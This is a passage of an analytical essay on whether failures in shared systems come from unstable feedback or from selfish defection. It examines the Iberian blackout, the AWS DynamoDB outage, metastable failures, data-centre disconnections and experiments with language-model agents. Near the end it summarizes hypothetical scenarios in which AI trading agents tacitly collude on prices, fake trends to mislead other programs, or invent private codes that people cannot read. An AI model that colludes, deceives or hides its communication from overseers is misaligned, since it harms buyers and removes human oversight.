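The Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol, cutting exports to France and reconnecting ten or eleven lines in Spain (accounts differ). Both oscillations then died away. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the damping ratio rose from almost zero to about 6% for the faster oscillation and 4% for the slower one. At 6%, each swing is 31% smaller than the one before, and at 4% it is 22% smaller.

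The same measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power, and they and the lower exports reduced the current in the other lines. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

Neither the oscillations nor the side effects of damping them required a conflict of interest. The operators wanted both a steady grid and a moderate voltage, but the actions that steadied the grid also raised the voltage. A single company running every line in Europe would have faced the same choice. Retuning the faulty converter would presumably have prevented the first oscillation, and faster reactors could have dealt with the rising voltage. Spanish operators switched reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to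 connect the rest.

### Ninety seconds of disconnections

The collapse itself went as follows:

1. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants kept their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they also absorbed less. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the lost absorption at about 100 megavars. Smaller wind and solar units cut back or disconnected too.
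2. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption.
3. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz with an output of 727 megawatts disconnected.
4. Within the next two seconds, another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces.
5. By 12:33:19 the frequency was falling, and Spain and Portugal were losing step with the rest of Europe. Automatic defences cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage further.
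6. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, and the Iberian grid collapsed within seconds.

The disconnections in steps 2 to 4 removed 2,010 megawatts in about 20 seconds. Each one also removed reactive absorption, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Whether such a cascade stops depends on how much absorption each round removes compared with the one before. If losing 100 megavars of absorption disconnects plants that absorb 80 more, the next round removes 64 at the same ratio, and the total never exceeds 500. If it instead disconnects plants that absorb 120, every round is larger than the last.

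The operators could not easily have seen this coming. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the main network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses. But the relays that disconnect a plant often measure the voltage inside the plant or behind its transformer, where it can be too high while the main network looks normal. The official incident scale also counts only voltage violations longer than 30 seconds, and Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to the final report as quoted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN* (2026), a post on a law blog.

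If we take the plants' settings as given, the cascade was a case of dynamic instability. No plant gained from disconnecting, since it could no longer sell its power, and the same blackout would have happened if one owner had run all the plants with the same settings. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Heavier rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

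### What the generators had to gain

Incentives played a part in the settings. Spanish rules required conventional generators to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large generators fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and missing the 75% mark had no economic consequence. An owner who paid an engineer to correct the settings would have borne the whole cost and received a small part of the benefit.

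It is hard to tell whether any owner reasoned this way. In several cases the settings appeared to be the manufacturer's defaults, which suggests neglect more than calculation, and ENTSO-E's slides note that some generators may have had exemptions. PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* reports the Spanish government's finding that conventional plants on standby were not providing voltage control, but that does not show a motive either. The shared-objective test still gives a partial answer, because an owner who cared about the whole grid would have had a reason to check the settings, and these owners had very little. Retuning the same generators would also have helped, so either better incentives or technical changes could have improved the weak voltage support.

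Spanish regulations required the renewable plants to keep a fixed ratio, so they were not defecting when they did. Without that rule, their owners might still not have chosen to support the voltage, since Bialek notes that doing so has an opportunity cost for an inverter's owner. Portugal, which required its renewable plants to help control the voltage automatically, had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought down the Portuguese grid too.

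Prices probably played a part as well. POWER Magazine includes market design among the interacting causes because changes in plants' sales schedules led to fast changes in output. Following a schedule abruptly serves a plant's owner, and some plants had no limit on how fast they could change output. Where reactive power was held at a fixed ratio to output, it changed just as suddenly. Ordinary reactions to prices could therefore destabilise the grid, as in the market that Roozbehani and colleagues modelled. Slower changes in output would have weakened the link between prices and instability without altering what the owners wanted.

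Many plants also disconnected too readily. Some had relays set below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and some relays acted without waiting for a brief spike to pass. A sensitive relay protects its owner's equipment but leaves the neighbours with a higher voltage. But the regulations left almost no room for error anyway. Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some plants had to stay connected only up to 435, so an owner could follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the operator was allowed to reach.

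The panel did not assign liability, and no final ruling has done so since. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings in April 2026. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases concern "very serious" infringements. They are against Redeia, which owns the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, and the electricity companies Iberdrola and ANAT. The first proposed fines, which the CNMC had calculated by 3 December, are for minor infringements and cannot exceed €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that about fifty cases should close in March 2027 and that the CNMC is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. The CNMC has already reprimanded Red Eléctrica, but for how it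 restored the supply, according to González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026). A finding that a company broke a rule would not show whether it did so through carelessness or calculation.

### Amazon Web Services, 19 and 20 October 2025

For over 14 hours, services failed or worked badly in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Conflicts between owners cannot explain the outage, because one company owned every part that failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong.

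The outage started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has so many machines that software has to keep its DNS entries up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so that one can keep working if another fails.

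Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
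4. The faster Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one that was now in use.

A deletion left DynamoDB's main entry empty at 11:48 p.m. and put the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored all the entries by 2:25 a.m.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which two processes act. Like the delayed heating unit, the slow Enactor acted on an old reading. But the two programs collided only once, and the damage stayed the same until someone fixed it, rather than oscillating or growing. Both Enactors had the same objective, so the harm easily passes the shared-objective test. It also passes the retuning test in a broad sense, because it needed an unlucky order of events, and a check at the moment of overwriting would have stopped the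 old plan.

### The failures that came after the repair

The empty entry caused only about 18% of the outage, which went on for almost 12 hours after the repair. Other automated systems caused the rest as they tried to recover.

The first of these manages the physical servers on which AWS runs its customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and has to renew it every few minutes by checking the server's state. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB was down during the night. AWS could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before the manager could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

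Suppose the manager can handle 100 attempts a minute and an attempt expires after ten minutes. A queue of 500 clears in five minutes, but an attempt at the back of a queue of 5,000 would wait 50 minutes. It expires before its turn and a new attempt joins the queue, so the manager runs at full capacity but completes almost nothing.

AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", the term network engineers use for the internet's failures in the 1980s. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the managing machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28.

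The recovery then overloaded the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines, and some machines went into service before their settings arrived. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, rely on a separate system to test whether each machine is healthy. The new machines alternately failed and passed these tests, so the testing system kept removing them from service and putting them back. This flapping increased the testing system's workload and delayed its tests. The delays triggered an automatic response that took capacity out of service in whole zones, though much of it was working. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic response, and the connection errors stopped.

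As with route flap damping, a safety device had mistaken a temporary disturbance for a lasting fault.

By both tests, the overloaded lease manager and the flapping health checks are clear cases of dynamic instability. Every program had the same objective, to restore the service, and engineers ended both problems by slowing, restarting or disabling controllers. AWS's planned changes also leave the programs' objectives as they are. They include a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

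AWS wrote this account itself and had little reason to dwell on any decision to save money. But that commercial motive would have created a conflict between AWS and its customers, not between its programs.

### Metastable failure

Computer scientists call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), after observing such failures over years of running large systems. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, defines a metastable failure as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse" that begins with a temporary stress and persists after the stress has gone.

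The usual example is a retry storm, in which programs repeat requests that have not been answered in time. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per step. Its clients send 30 new requests per step, which normally leaves spare capacity, and repeat any request that has gone unanswered for four steps.

The size of a surge can determine whether the overload continues after the surge ends. Suppose a server can answer 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. If a surge leaves 100 extra requests in the queue, clients wait about three steps, nobody repeats a request, and the spare capacity of 5 per step clears the queue in 20 steps. If the surge leaves 200, clients wait almost six steps, which is long enough that each one sends its request twice. The server then receives 60 requests per step, so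 the queue grows, and the longer wait causes more repeats.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describe three states a system can be in. In the stable state, it recovers from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, it works normally until a large enough disturbance pushes it into the metastable state, where it stays. They searched hundreds of public incident reports and, counting one case from inside Twitter, found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Most of those with a known duration lasted hours, and one lasted more than three days. Repeated requests sustained over half of the failures, and engineers ended more than half by cutting the load directly. The failure of AWS's lease manager fits this description well, because the trigger was gone by 2:25 a.m. but the manager recovered only after engineers limited its work.

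Farahbakhsh and colleagues look for the cause in how components interact. They define a metastable fault as a loop of components that would each settle alone but can unsettle the next one in the loop. In the retry storm, the server clears its queue in order of arrival, including repeats of requests it has already answered, and the client resends its request to get an answer. Each response is reasonable, but each makes the other's problem worse. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that a metastable failure cannot occur without such a loop, although a loop does not always lead to a failure. Whether it does depends on the order of events. The storm dies down if the server answers new requests before repeats, or if clients wait longer after each attempt.

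This is the strongest support from cloud computing for the view that unstable interaction is the likelier harm. The definition requires components that can all settle together, and the remedies change only timing and order. The failures don't always look like overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found one on a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers oscillated.

Incentives affect how often a system is vulnerable. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the operator can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database every second. Operators knowingly run systems this way because it is much cheaper, while their customers bear part of the losses from an outage. An operator that gave full weight to its customers'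 losses might keep more spare capacity. It would then have fewer metastable failures, even though the feedback loops that sustain them would remain.

### Data centres in Northern Virginia, 2024 and 2026

In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid almost at once in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centres. A larger loss occurred there on 22 July 2026. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, reports that a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led numerous data centres to switch to their backup supplies, and puts the lost demand at roughly 3,000 megawatts. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives 3,800 megawatts and calls the event the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, the grid operator for the region from Washington to Chicago.

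Losing demand can be as disruptive as losing a power plant, because generators keep producing power that nobody is using and the surplus speeds them up. In 2026 a loss of demand made the frequency jump across the whole eastern grid of North America. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the loss was about 3% of PJM's demand. A power-quality monitoring company told McLaughlin that the grid took about ten minutes to stabilise fully and that its customers saw flickering lights. PJM said that its reliability had not suffered. The harm was small, and the concern is what a larger loss would do.

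Leaving the grid makes sense for each data centre, because a dip in voltage can interrupt its servers and it has already paid for backup power. One centre's choice makes little difference to the grid. For example, if ten similar centres share a region, each might avoid an expected loss of $100,000 by switching to backup, but add $200,000 to the expected cost of a disturbance, which all ten share equally. A centre that switches saves $100,000 and bears $20,000 of the cost it adds, so it does better to switch whatever the others do. If all ten switch, each saves $100,000 but bears $200,000 in added costs. This meets both of Dawes's conditions for a social dilemma.

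The real situation differs from the example in two ways. First, a grid can easily absorb the loss of one or two centres and is in danger only when many disconnect together, so an owner may never have thought of its own centre as part of the problem. Second, much of the harm would fall on households and other companies. If the centres bear little of it themselves, they are passing a risk on to everyone else rather than facing a dilemma with one another.

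The result of the shared-objective test depends on the objective. If one company had owned every centre and cared only about its servers, all of them would still have switched. If that company also had to keep the grid running, it would have had a reason to keep some centres connected or delay their switching. The harm therefore comes from an objective that leaves out the grid, not from rivalry among the data centres, which gain nothing from one another's departure. Retuning should work too, as long as the servers can tolerate a short dip in voltage. Equipment that waited a little longer, or accepted a wider range of voltages, would have stayed connected through the fault.

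The centres disconnected in response to the same fault and not to one another, so this was not a feedback loop in the ordinary sense, though it could have started one. In Spain, the loss of demand raised the voltage and led more plants to disconnect, but in Virginia the existing controls brought the grid back to normal before anything similar happened.

### Rules for staying connected

Regulators already require many power plants to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance, which is called ride-through, and they are now extending this requirement to data centres. In North America, NERC issued an alert about large computing loads in May 2026. Its working group on these loads has also drafted a white paper with eight recommendations, one of which is to start from a rule that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has developed with the companies involved. The rule sets out which voltages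 and frequencies a large computing load must ride through and how the load returns to normal, because thousands of megawatts coming back too quickly would disturb the grid again.

Binding standards for computing loads are close. PJM said in August that it was considering its own ride-through requirements, and in November both NERC and PJM sent proposals to the federal energy regulator, FERC (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC must file its first standards for these loads with FERC by the end of 2026, and FERC has ordered a plan for further standards by 31 March 2027.

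Like the joint studies of new power plants, a ride-through rule affects both dynamics and incentives. It changes thresholds and waiting times, and it stops owners from protecting their servers in ways that harm the grid. Spain's experience suggests that enforcing such a rule is harder than writing it. Spanish plants were already supposed to withstand certain voltages, but many had relays that did not comply. The European panel recommended that grid operators check relay settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, and that regulators use penalties and rewards to make companies meet their obligations.

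### The causes side by side

| Link in the chain | Would it have remained with a shared objective? | Would retuning have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Iberia:** 0.63-hertz oscillation | Yes | Probably, by correcting the converter's controls |
| **Iberia:** damping measures raised the voltage | Yes | Probably, with automatic reactors |
| **Iberia:** weak voltage support from conventional plants | Perhaps not, since owners had little reason to improve it | Probably |
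| **Iberia:** plants disconnected too readily | Partly, since the rules also left almost no margin | Probably, with higher thresholds and short delays |
| **AWS:** empty directory entry | Yes | Yes, with a check at the moment of overwriting |
| **AWS:** overloaded lease manager | Yes | Yes, as limiting the work and restarting machines showed |
| **AWS:** flapping health checks | Yes | Probably, with a limit on removals |
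| **Virginia:** data centres left together | Probably not, if the objective included the grid | Probably, if the servers can tolerate the dip |

Most of the rows point to dynamics, but their number depends on how finely one divides each event, and three cases chosen for being large and well documented cannot show how often either harm occurs. Studying outages also favours instability, because power failures and crashed services attract investigators within hours, while strategic defection often does its damage without interrupting anything. For example, J.P. Morgan's bids in California made electricity more expensive but would not appear on any list of blackouts.

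Huang and colleagues attribute at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade to metastable failure, which is the closest figure we have to a frequency. That share is substantial, but AWS owns all the controllers in its system, so they had no other owner's controllers to exploit.

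## Whether learning and AI controllers change the balance

Most of the controllers described so far follow fixed rules, but engineers are now building controllers that learn from experience or use a language model to choose their actions. These newer controllers might be less stable together, because nobody knows in advance how strongly they will react. They might also be better at taking more than their share.

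### Two programs in one 5G cell

In the most direct experiment, by Natanzi and Tang, two programs share the capacity of a mobile network cell. The cell has 51 resource blocks, which are small portions of its radio band. It divides them between two slices, one for traffic that needs quick responses and one for traffic that needs a steady data rate. Each slice has a quota of blocks, and the network scales the quotas down if their total exceeds a cap.

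The latency program raises the first slice's quota by 2 blocks when packets take more than 18 milliseconds to arrive. It also raises the second slice's quota by 2 when that slice gets less than 8 megabits per second. The energy program lowers the cap by 2 blocks when traffic uses less than 72% of it, and raises the cap by 2 when traffic uses more than 92%. Each program acts every five seconds, and the loop delay is about seven seconds. Natanzi and Tang expected the following loop:

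1. The latency program raises the first slice's quota to shorten delays.
2. The energy program treats the spare capacity as waste and lowers the cap.
3. The lower cap lengthens the delays.
4. The latency program raises the quota again.

They compared four arrangements: no programs, the latency program alone, both programs, and both programs with an arbiter. Each arrangement had five runs of six minutes, during which the first slice's traffic twice rose by about half and fell back. The arbiter let a change through only if it passed three checks:

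- **Feasibility:** the quotas still fit within the cap, and the first slice keeps a minimum quota.
- **Dwell time:** nobody has changed the same setting in the past eight seconds.
- **Deadband:** the change is at least one block.

If two proposals conflicted, the one that protected response times took priority. The table gives the averages. The averages for the swings leave out the first 40 seconds of each run.

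| | No programs | Latency program only | Both programs | Both, with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swing of the cap (blocks)** | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| **Swing of the cap, second rise in traffic only** | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| **Swing of the first slice's quota (blocks)** | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| **Second slice below its data rate** | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| **First slice too slow** | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

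Natanzi and Tang conclude that the two programs together destabilise something that neither disturbs alone, and that arbitration cures it.

### What the 5G results support

The shortage in the second slice was worse when the latency program ran alone (55.0%) than when both programs ran (40.2%), so it is not an effect of interaction. The latency program's quota also swung more when it ran alone.

The swing of the cap is better evidence, but it should be compared with a run of only the energy program, and Natanzi and Tang report no such run. They write that the swing is zero whenever either program runs alone, but with only the latency program running, the cap stayed still because that program cannot change it.

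The energy program would probably have moved the cap by itself. In separate tests, 13 blocks carried 17 megabits per second and 38 blocks carried 43. At those rates, the 30 megabits per second at the start of each run needed 23 to 26 blocks, or about half of the initial cap of 48. That is well below 72%, so the program would have begun lowering the cap at once. The results with both programs are consistent with this, because much of the cap's movement came at the start. It swung by 18.8 blocks over the full run, but by 8.4 after the first 40 seconds.

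The swing shows little sign of recurring. During the second rise in traffic, the cap swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. A single step is 2 blocks, so the cap moved by at most one step in four of the five runs.

The arbiter's success is also hard to interpret as retuning. It rejected 548 proposals, 537 because the quotas would no longer have fitted within the cap and 11 because of the dwell time. It mostly stopped the energy program from taking capacity already committed to the quotas, which settles the conflict of aims by giving one side priority. The dwell time might have mattered more on its own, since proposals that failed the cap check may never have reached the dwell-time check.

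The second slice did about as well with no programs running as it did under arbitration, and the first slice did better. The first slice did poorly under every arrangement, largely because the test equipment ran real 5G software over a simulated radio link with erratic delays. Even so, the slice that the arbiter favoured did no better under arbitration than with no programs.

Natanzi and Tang gave both programs fixed rules so that nobody could attribute the result to the sophistication of either one. The experiment is about a loop that AI agents might form, but neither program learns.

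### A cycle or a drift

Natanzi and Tang also sketch a proof that the two programs must enter a limit cycle. It assumes that the latency program responds to a lower cap by raising the quota, and that the energy program responds to a higher quota by lowering the cap. But if the programs take turns, these responses make a cap that is slightly too low even lower. If each round multiplies the error by 1.2, for example, a cap that starts 1 block too low is next 1.2 blocks too low, then 1.44, then 1.73. The error never changes sign, so the cap drifts to a limit instead of oscillating.

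In the sketch, the settings can take only finitely many values, so they must eventually repeat. The sketch's conclusion that they must cycle doesn't follow from the instability of the balance point, because they could also come to rest somewhere else, for example with the cap at its maximum and the quota at its minimum.

The settings can cycle if both programs jump to their best responses at the same time. When the cap and the quota are both too high, each program cuts its own setting too far, and next time both raise them too far, like the two heating units with *k* = 1.2. These programs move only 2 blocks at a time, which makes a drift more likely, although the delay could still cause some swing.

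The predicted cycle also has a minimum size: the step multiplied by the loop delay, measured in control periods and rounded up. A seven-second delay rounds up to two five-second periods, so the swing should be at least 4 blocks. Only one of the five runs reached that during the second rise in traffic, so either the conditions of the proof did not hold or the programs had settled. The experiment is good evidence that conflicting programs can shift a shared setting, but the evidence that they keep it oscillating is weak.

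### Language models that choose alike

Experiments with language models give clearer results. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads for their commute. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an equal split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each copy had a record of its own last five journeys and the goal of keeping its journey short.

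Without a traffic report, the agents swung from one road to the other. In one run the split was 29 to 21, so four drivers needed to move to even the split. All 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 drivers on one road. Across ten runs, about 99% of agents changed roads each day and the average journey took 96 minutes. This is the problem of too much total gain, because each copy responds to the whole error. If each of the 29 had switched with probability 1/7, about four would have moved.

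A report naming the emptier road cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the report and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes, and about 96% of the agents were still on the same crowded road after 100 rounds.

With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who switched alone would have cut their journey from 95 minutes to 26, so selfishness cannot explain why the agents stayed. They stayed because they expected the others to leave. A greedier or more observant agent would have helped everyone by moving.

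Groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes with or without the warning, perhaps because some habitually followed the report and others habitually avoided it. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. By pursuing their own interest, the people also lowered the group's average to 71 minutes, from about 96 in groups made up only of agents.

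The result depends on the model and its reasoning setting. When Ezaki and colleagues let the same GPT model reason before choosing, the average journey time under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Models from Anthropic and Google also moved towards avoiding the emptier road, but the warning added only 3 to 5 minutes to their journeys.

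The load on cloud servers can swing in the same way. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two servers, one that could take 6 jobs a round and one that could take 2. The agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server, and then the 10 whose jobs it had rejected all chose the smaller one. The remaining 8 all went back to the larger. This happened in all 12 groups. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

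The same researchers found a simple way to spread the agents out. Nine agents had one round left, in which the two servers could finish 8 jobs between them. Copies of GPT-6.1 Sol all chose the larger server, so only 6 jobs finished, though an agent that chose the other server would have been certain to succeed. Then each agent received a random number, with no instruction about how to use it:

| Jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
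|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The numbers helped only when they differed within a group, which suggests that the agents' similarity was the problem. They did not help Claude Haiku 5.5, which chose the larger server every time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that simple programs that picked at random with well-chosen probabilities often did better than agents relying purely on a language model's reasoning.

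Mixing different models is a less reliable remedy. In Johnson's experiment, a mixture of learning models increased overload when capacity was scarce but brought it close to zero when the resource could serve well over half of the agents. Changing how the shared state is described is also unreliable. According to *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), the same description had opposite effects on GPT and Claude, so no tested wording consistently made agents act together or apart.

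### Cars that fail to keep in step

The agents on the two roads were too similar, but agents that must move together can be too different. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people drove round a 230-metre circle at about 30 kilometres an hour. Waves of stopping and starting soon appeared, though nothing blocked the road. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) repeated this in simulation, with a small language model, GLM-4-Flash, choosing each car's change of speed every half second. A rule-based safety layer prevented collisions.

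The language-model cars formed waves too. Their speeds averaged 5.44 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. When fixed rules controlled all 22 cars, the average was 7.81 and the standard deviation was below 0.001. With two language-model cars among the 22, traffic never jammed. With five, it jammed in 6 of 11 runs, and with six, it jammed in all ten. When only 10 cars shared the circle, traffic flowed freely even if the language model drove all of them.

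The jam began with small inconsistencies in how the model treated cars in similar situations. At one moment, three cars were each about 5 metres behind the car ahead and closing slowly. The model slowed two of them by 0.1 metres per second and sped the third up by 0.5. Such differences narrowed the gaps until the safety layer braked hard, and the braking spread backwards from car to car. All the cars had the same instructions and none gained from the jam, so the instability did not come from a conflict of interest.

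Qi and Guan describe this as a new mechanism. They gave rule-based cars random disturbances, varied settings or a half-second delay, and none of these produced comparable waves. But they did not measure how strongly the language model reacts when a gap shrinks. If it overreacts, random differences between its answers could set off an ordinary instability caused by high gain. The study also used only one model, with only three runs for most settings.

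The simulation may understate the problem, because simulated time stopped while the model worked out its answers. Qi and Guan estimate that a five-minute run with 13,200 decisions took 10 to 15 hours, with three requests in progress at a time. That works out to 8 to 12 seconds per decision, and each car needs a decision every half second. A large model can therefore add a dangerous delay to the control loop, which is a separate risk from the common worry that AI controllers will act too fast for anyone to intervene.

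### Learned controllers on power grids

Learning can also make a system more stable. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) trained controllers to steady the generators in a simulated grid. After a fault that was not in their training, the controllers brought every generator to within 1% of its normal frequency in about six seconds. One of the conventional controllers in the comparison failed in every trial. *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions* (2025) applies learning to the kind of oscillation that damaged the Texas wind farms. The learning program adjusts the gains of a simulated wind farm's controls and receives a higher reward when the oscillation is weaker, which automates the retuning that engineers did by hand.

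The benefit depends on whether training includes the other controllers. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) considers homes in which learning agents help keep the local voltage within limits. Each agent trains alone and learns to charge when the voltage is high and discharge when it is low, which is right for one home. But the voltage at each home also depends on the neighbours, and together the agents charge or discharge too much. They have the same aim, but each has learned a gain that would suit it if no other agent were acting. The heating units that were each tested alone had the same problem.

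### Scenarios for a smart grid

No one has yet run a grid in which AI agents trade and control power at every level. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine one and describe four ways it could go wrong. These are scenarios, not experiments:

- **Herding.** Trading programs buy power after an optimistic forecast. Other programs follow the rising price, news reports attract more buyers, and eventually the price collapses.
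- **Tacit collusion.** One seller's program tries a higher price, and a competitor's program learns that it earns more by matching the rise than by undercutting it. Prices stay high without any agreement.
- **Chaotic markets.** Some programs follow trends, some bet against them and some fake them to mislead the rest. Prices swing unpredictably.
- **Private signals.** Agents invent their own code to coordinate the grid. People cannot read it, so a fault or an attacker can disrupt the coordination unnoticed, and the failure spreads into a blackout.

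Herding is dynamic instability, while tacit collusion is a conflict between sellers and buyers in which prices settle at a harmful level. The third scenario resembles the flash crash, since the programs' opposed interests drive the swings. Programs that bet against a trend also provide some damping, because they sell when others buy.

The evidence for the scenarios is uneven. For collusion, Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of electric-car charging companies in which learning programs scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, which they interpret as moderate collusion. For private signals, they cite experiments in which agents invented codes, and separate work on attacks and cascading failures, but no case in which invented codes led to an attack or a cascading failure. Communication between agents can also be useful. In another study they cite, agents that learned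 when to communicate exchanged 30 to 40% fewer messages while keeping the grid's voltage at least as stable.

### Which way the balance moves

The best reason to expect more instability is that a learning controller can change after engineers have tested it. A pair of heating units with *k* = 0.6 stays stable as long as *k* does not change. If both units learn to react more strongly, the pair can become unstable without anyone changing a setting. Natanzi and Tang argue that such conflicts arise only while the agents are running, so static analysis before installation cannot find them. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* finds no general method for checking, during operation, that independent AI controllers remain compatible.

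Opacity is a weaker reason, because an engineer can measure how a controller reacts without understanding why. In the server experiments, the researchers estimated how often an agent made each choice for a given prompt, then used those frequencies to predict how many jobs a new group would finish. Where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs. But such estimates hold only for tested situations, and they go out of date when the model changes.

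Foresight and communication should help in simple cases, such as two heating units that could agree to take turns. But foresight did not help the commuters who avoided an empty road because they expected everyone else to take it. Anticipating others works badly when everyone does it the same way. Johnson also cites a test in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones at sharing a limited resource, so more capable models will not necessarily solve this problem.

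The same abilities could make defection more effective. A program that predicts its competitors' behavior can find out when withholding supply is profitable, and programs that communicate can fix prices. The earlier experiments with language models on shared resources show that selfish strategies can spread and do great damage. In electricity use, defection and instability may occur together. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) studies people who let agents schedule their consumption, and treats the problem as a social dilemma. It warns that many existing methods may only move the peak in demand to another hour. If every agent chooses the same cheap hour, the new peak could result from the agents' selfishness, their similarity or both.

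So far, the traffic and server experiments point more towards failures in which nobody gains, but this is partly because of how they were designed. With two roads or two servers, an agent did best for itself by choosing the less crowded one, so greed would usually have reduced the crowding. In the fishing and energy experiments, agents are rewarded for taking more, so greed can do more harm. The number of experiments of each kind depends on what researchers chose to study, so it can't show which harm is more likely.

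Some of these failures are also not dynamic instability. The commuters all stayed on one crowded road, so their behavior neither oscillated nor diverged, and reacting faster or more slowly would not have moved them off it. Like the two drivers who pulled to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle, they needed different information or different habits. In one variation, Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to only 5 of 20 agents and travel-time figures to the rest. The average journey took 65 minutes, compared with 95 when all 20 received the warning. If a few companies supply the models behind most controllers, this kind of failure could become more common than it was among older controllers.

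It could also fade as models improve. A commuter that worked out it could save 69 minutes by switching would leave the crowded road. But a trading program that could calculate its own advantage that well might also discover bids like J.P. Morgan's. None of these experiments tested whether it would.

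## What each view predicts, and which tests and remedies follow

The instability view, the defection view and the mixed view lead to different predictions about what engineers should find in the records of a shared system. The mixed view holds that nobody can separate the two harms.

| | Instability view | Defection view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape of the data** | Oscillation with a period that follows the loop delay, or a runaway, because corrections arrive late | A lasting shift in shares or a stock that stays low, because taking more pays every day | Swings that change when payoffs change, because payoffs affect how strongly owners react |
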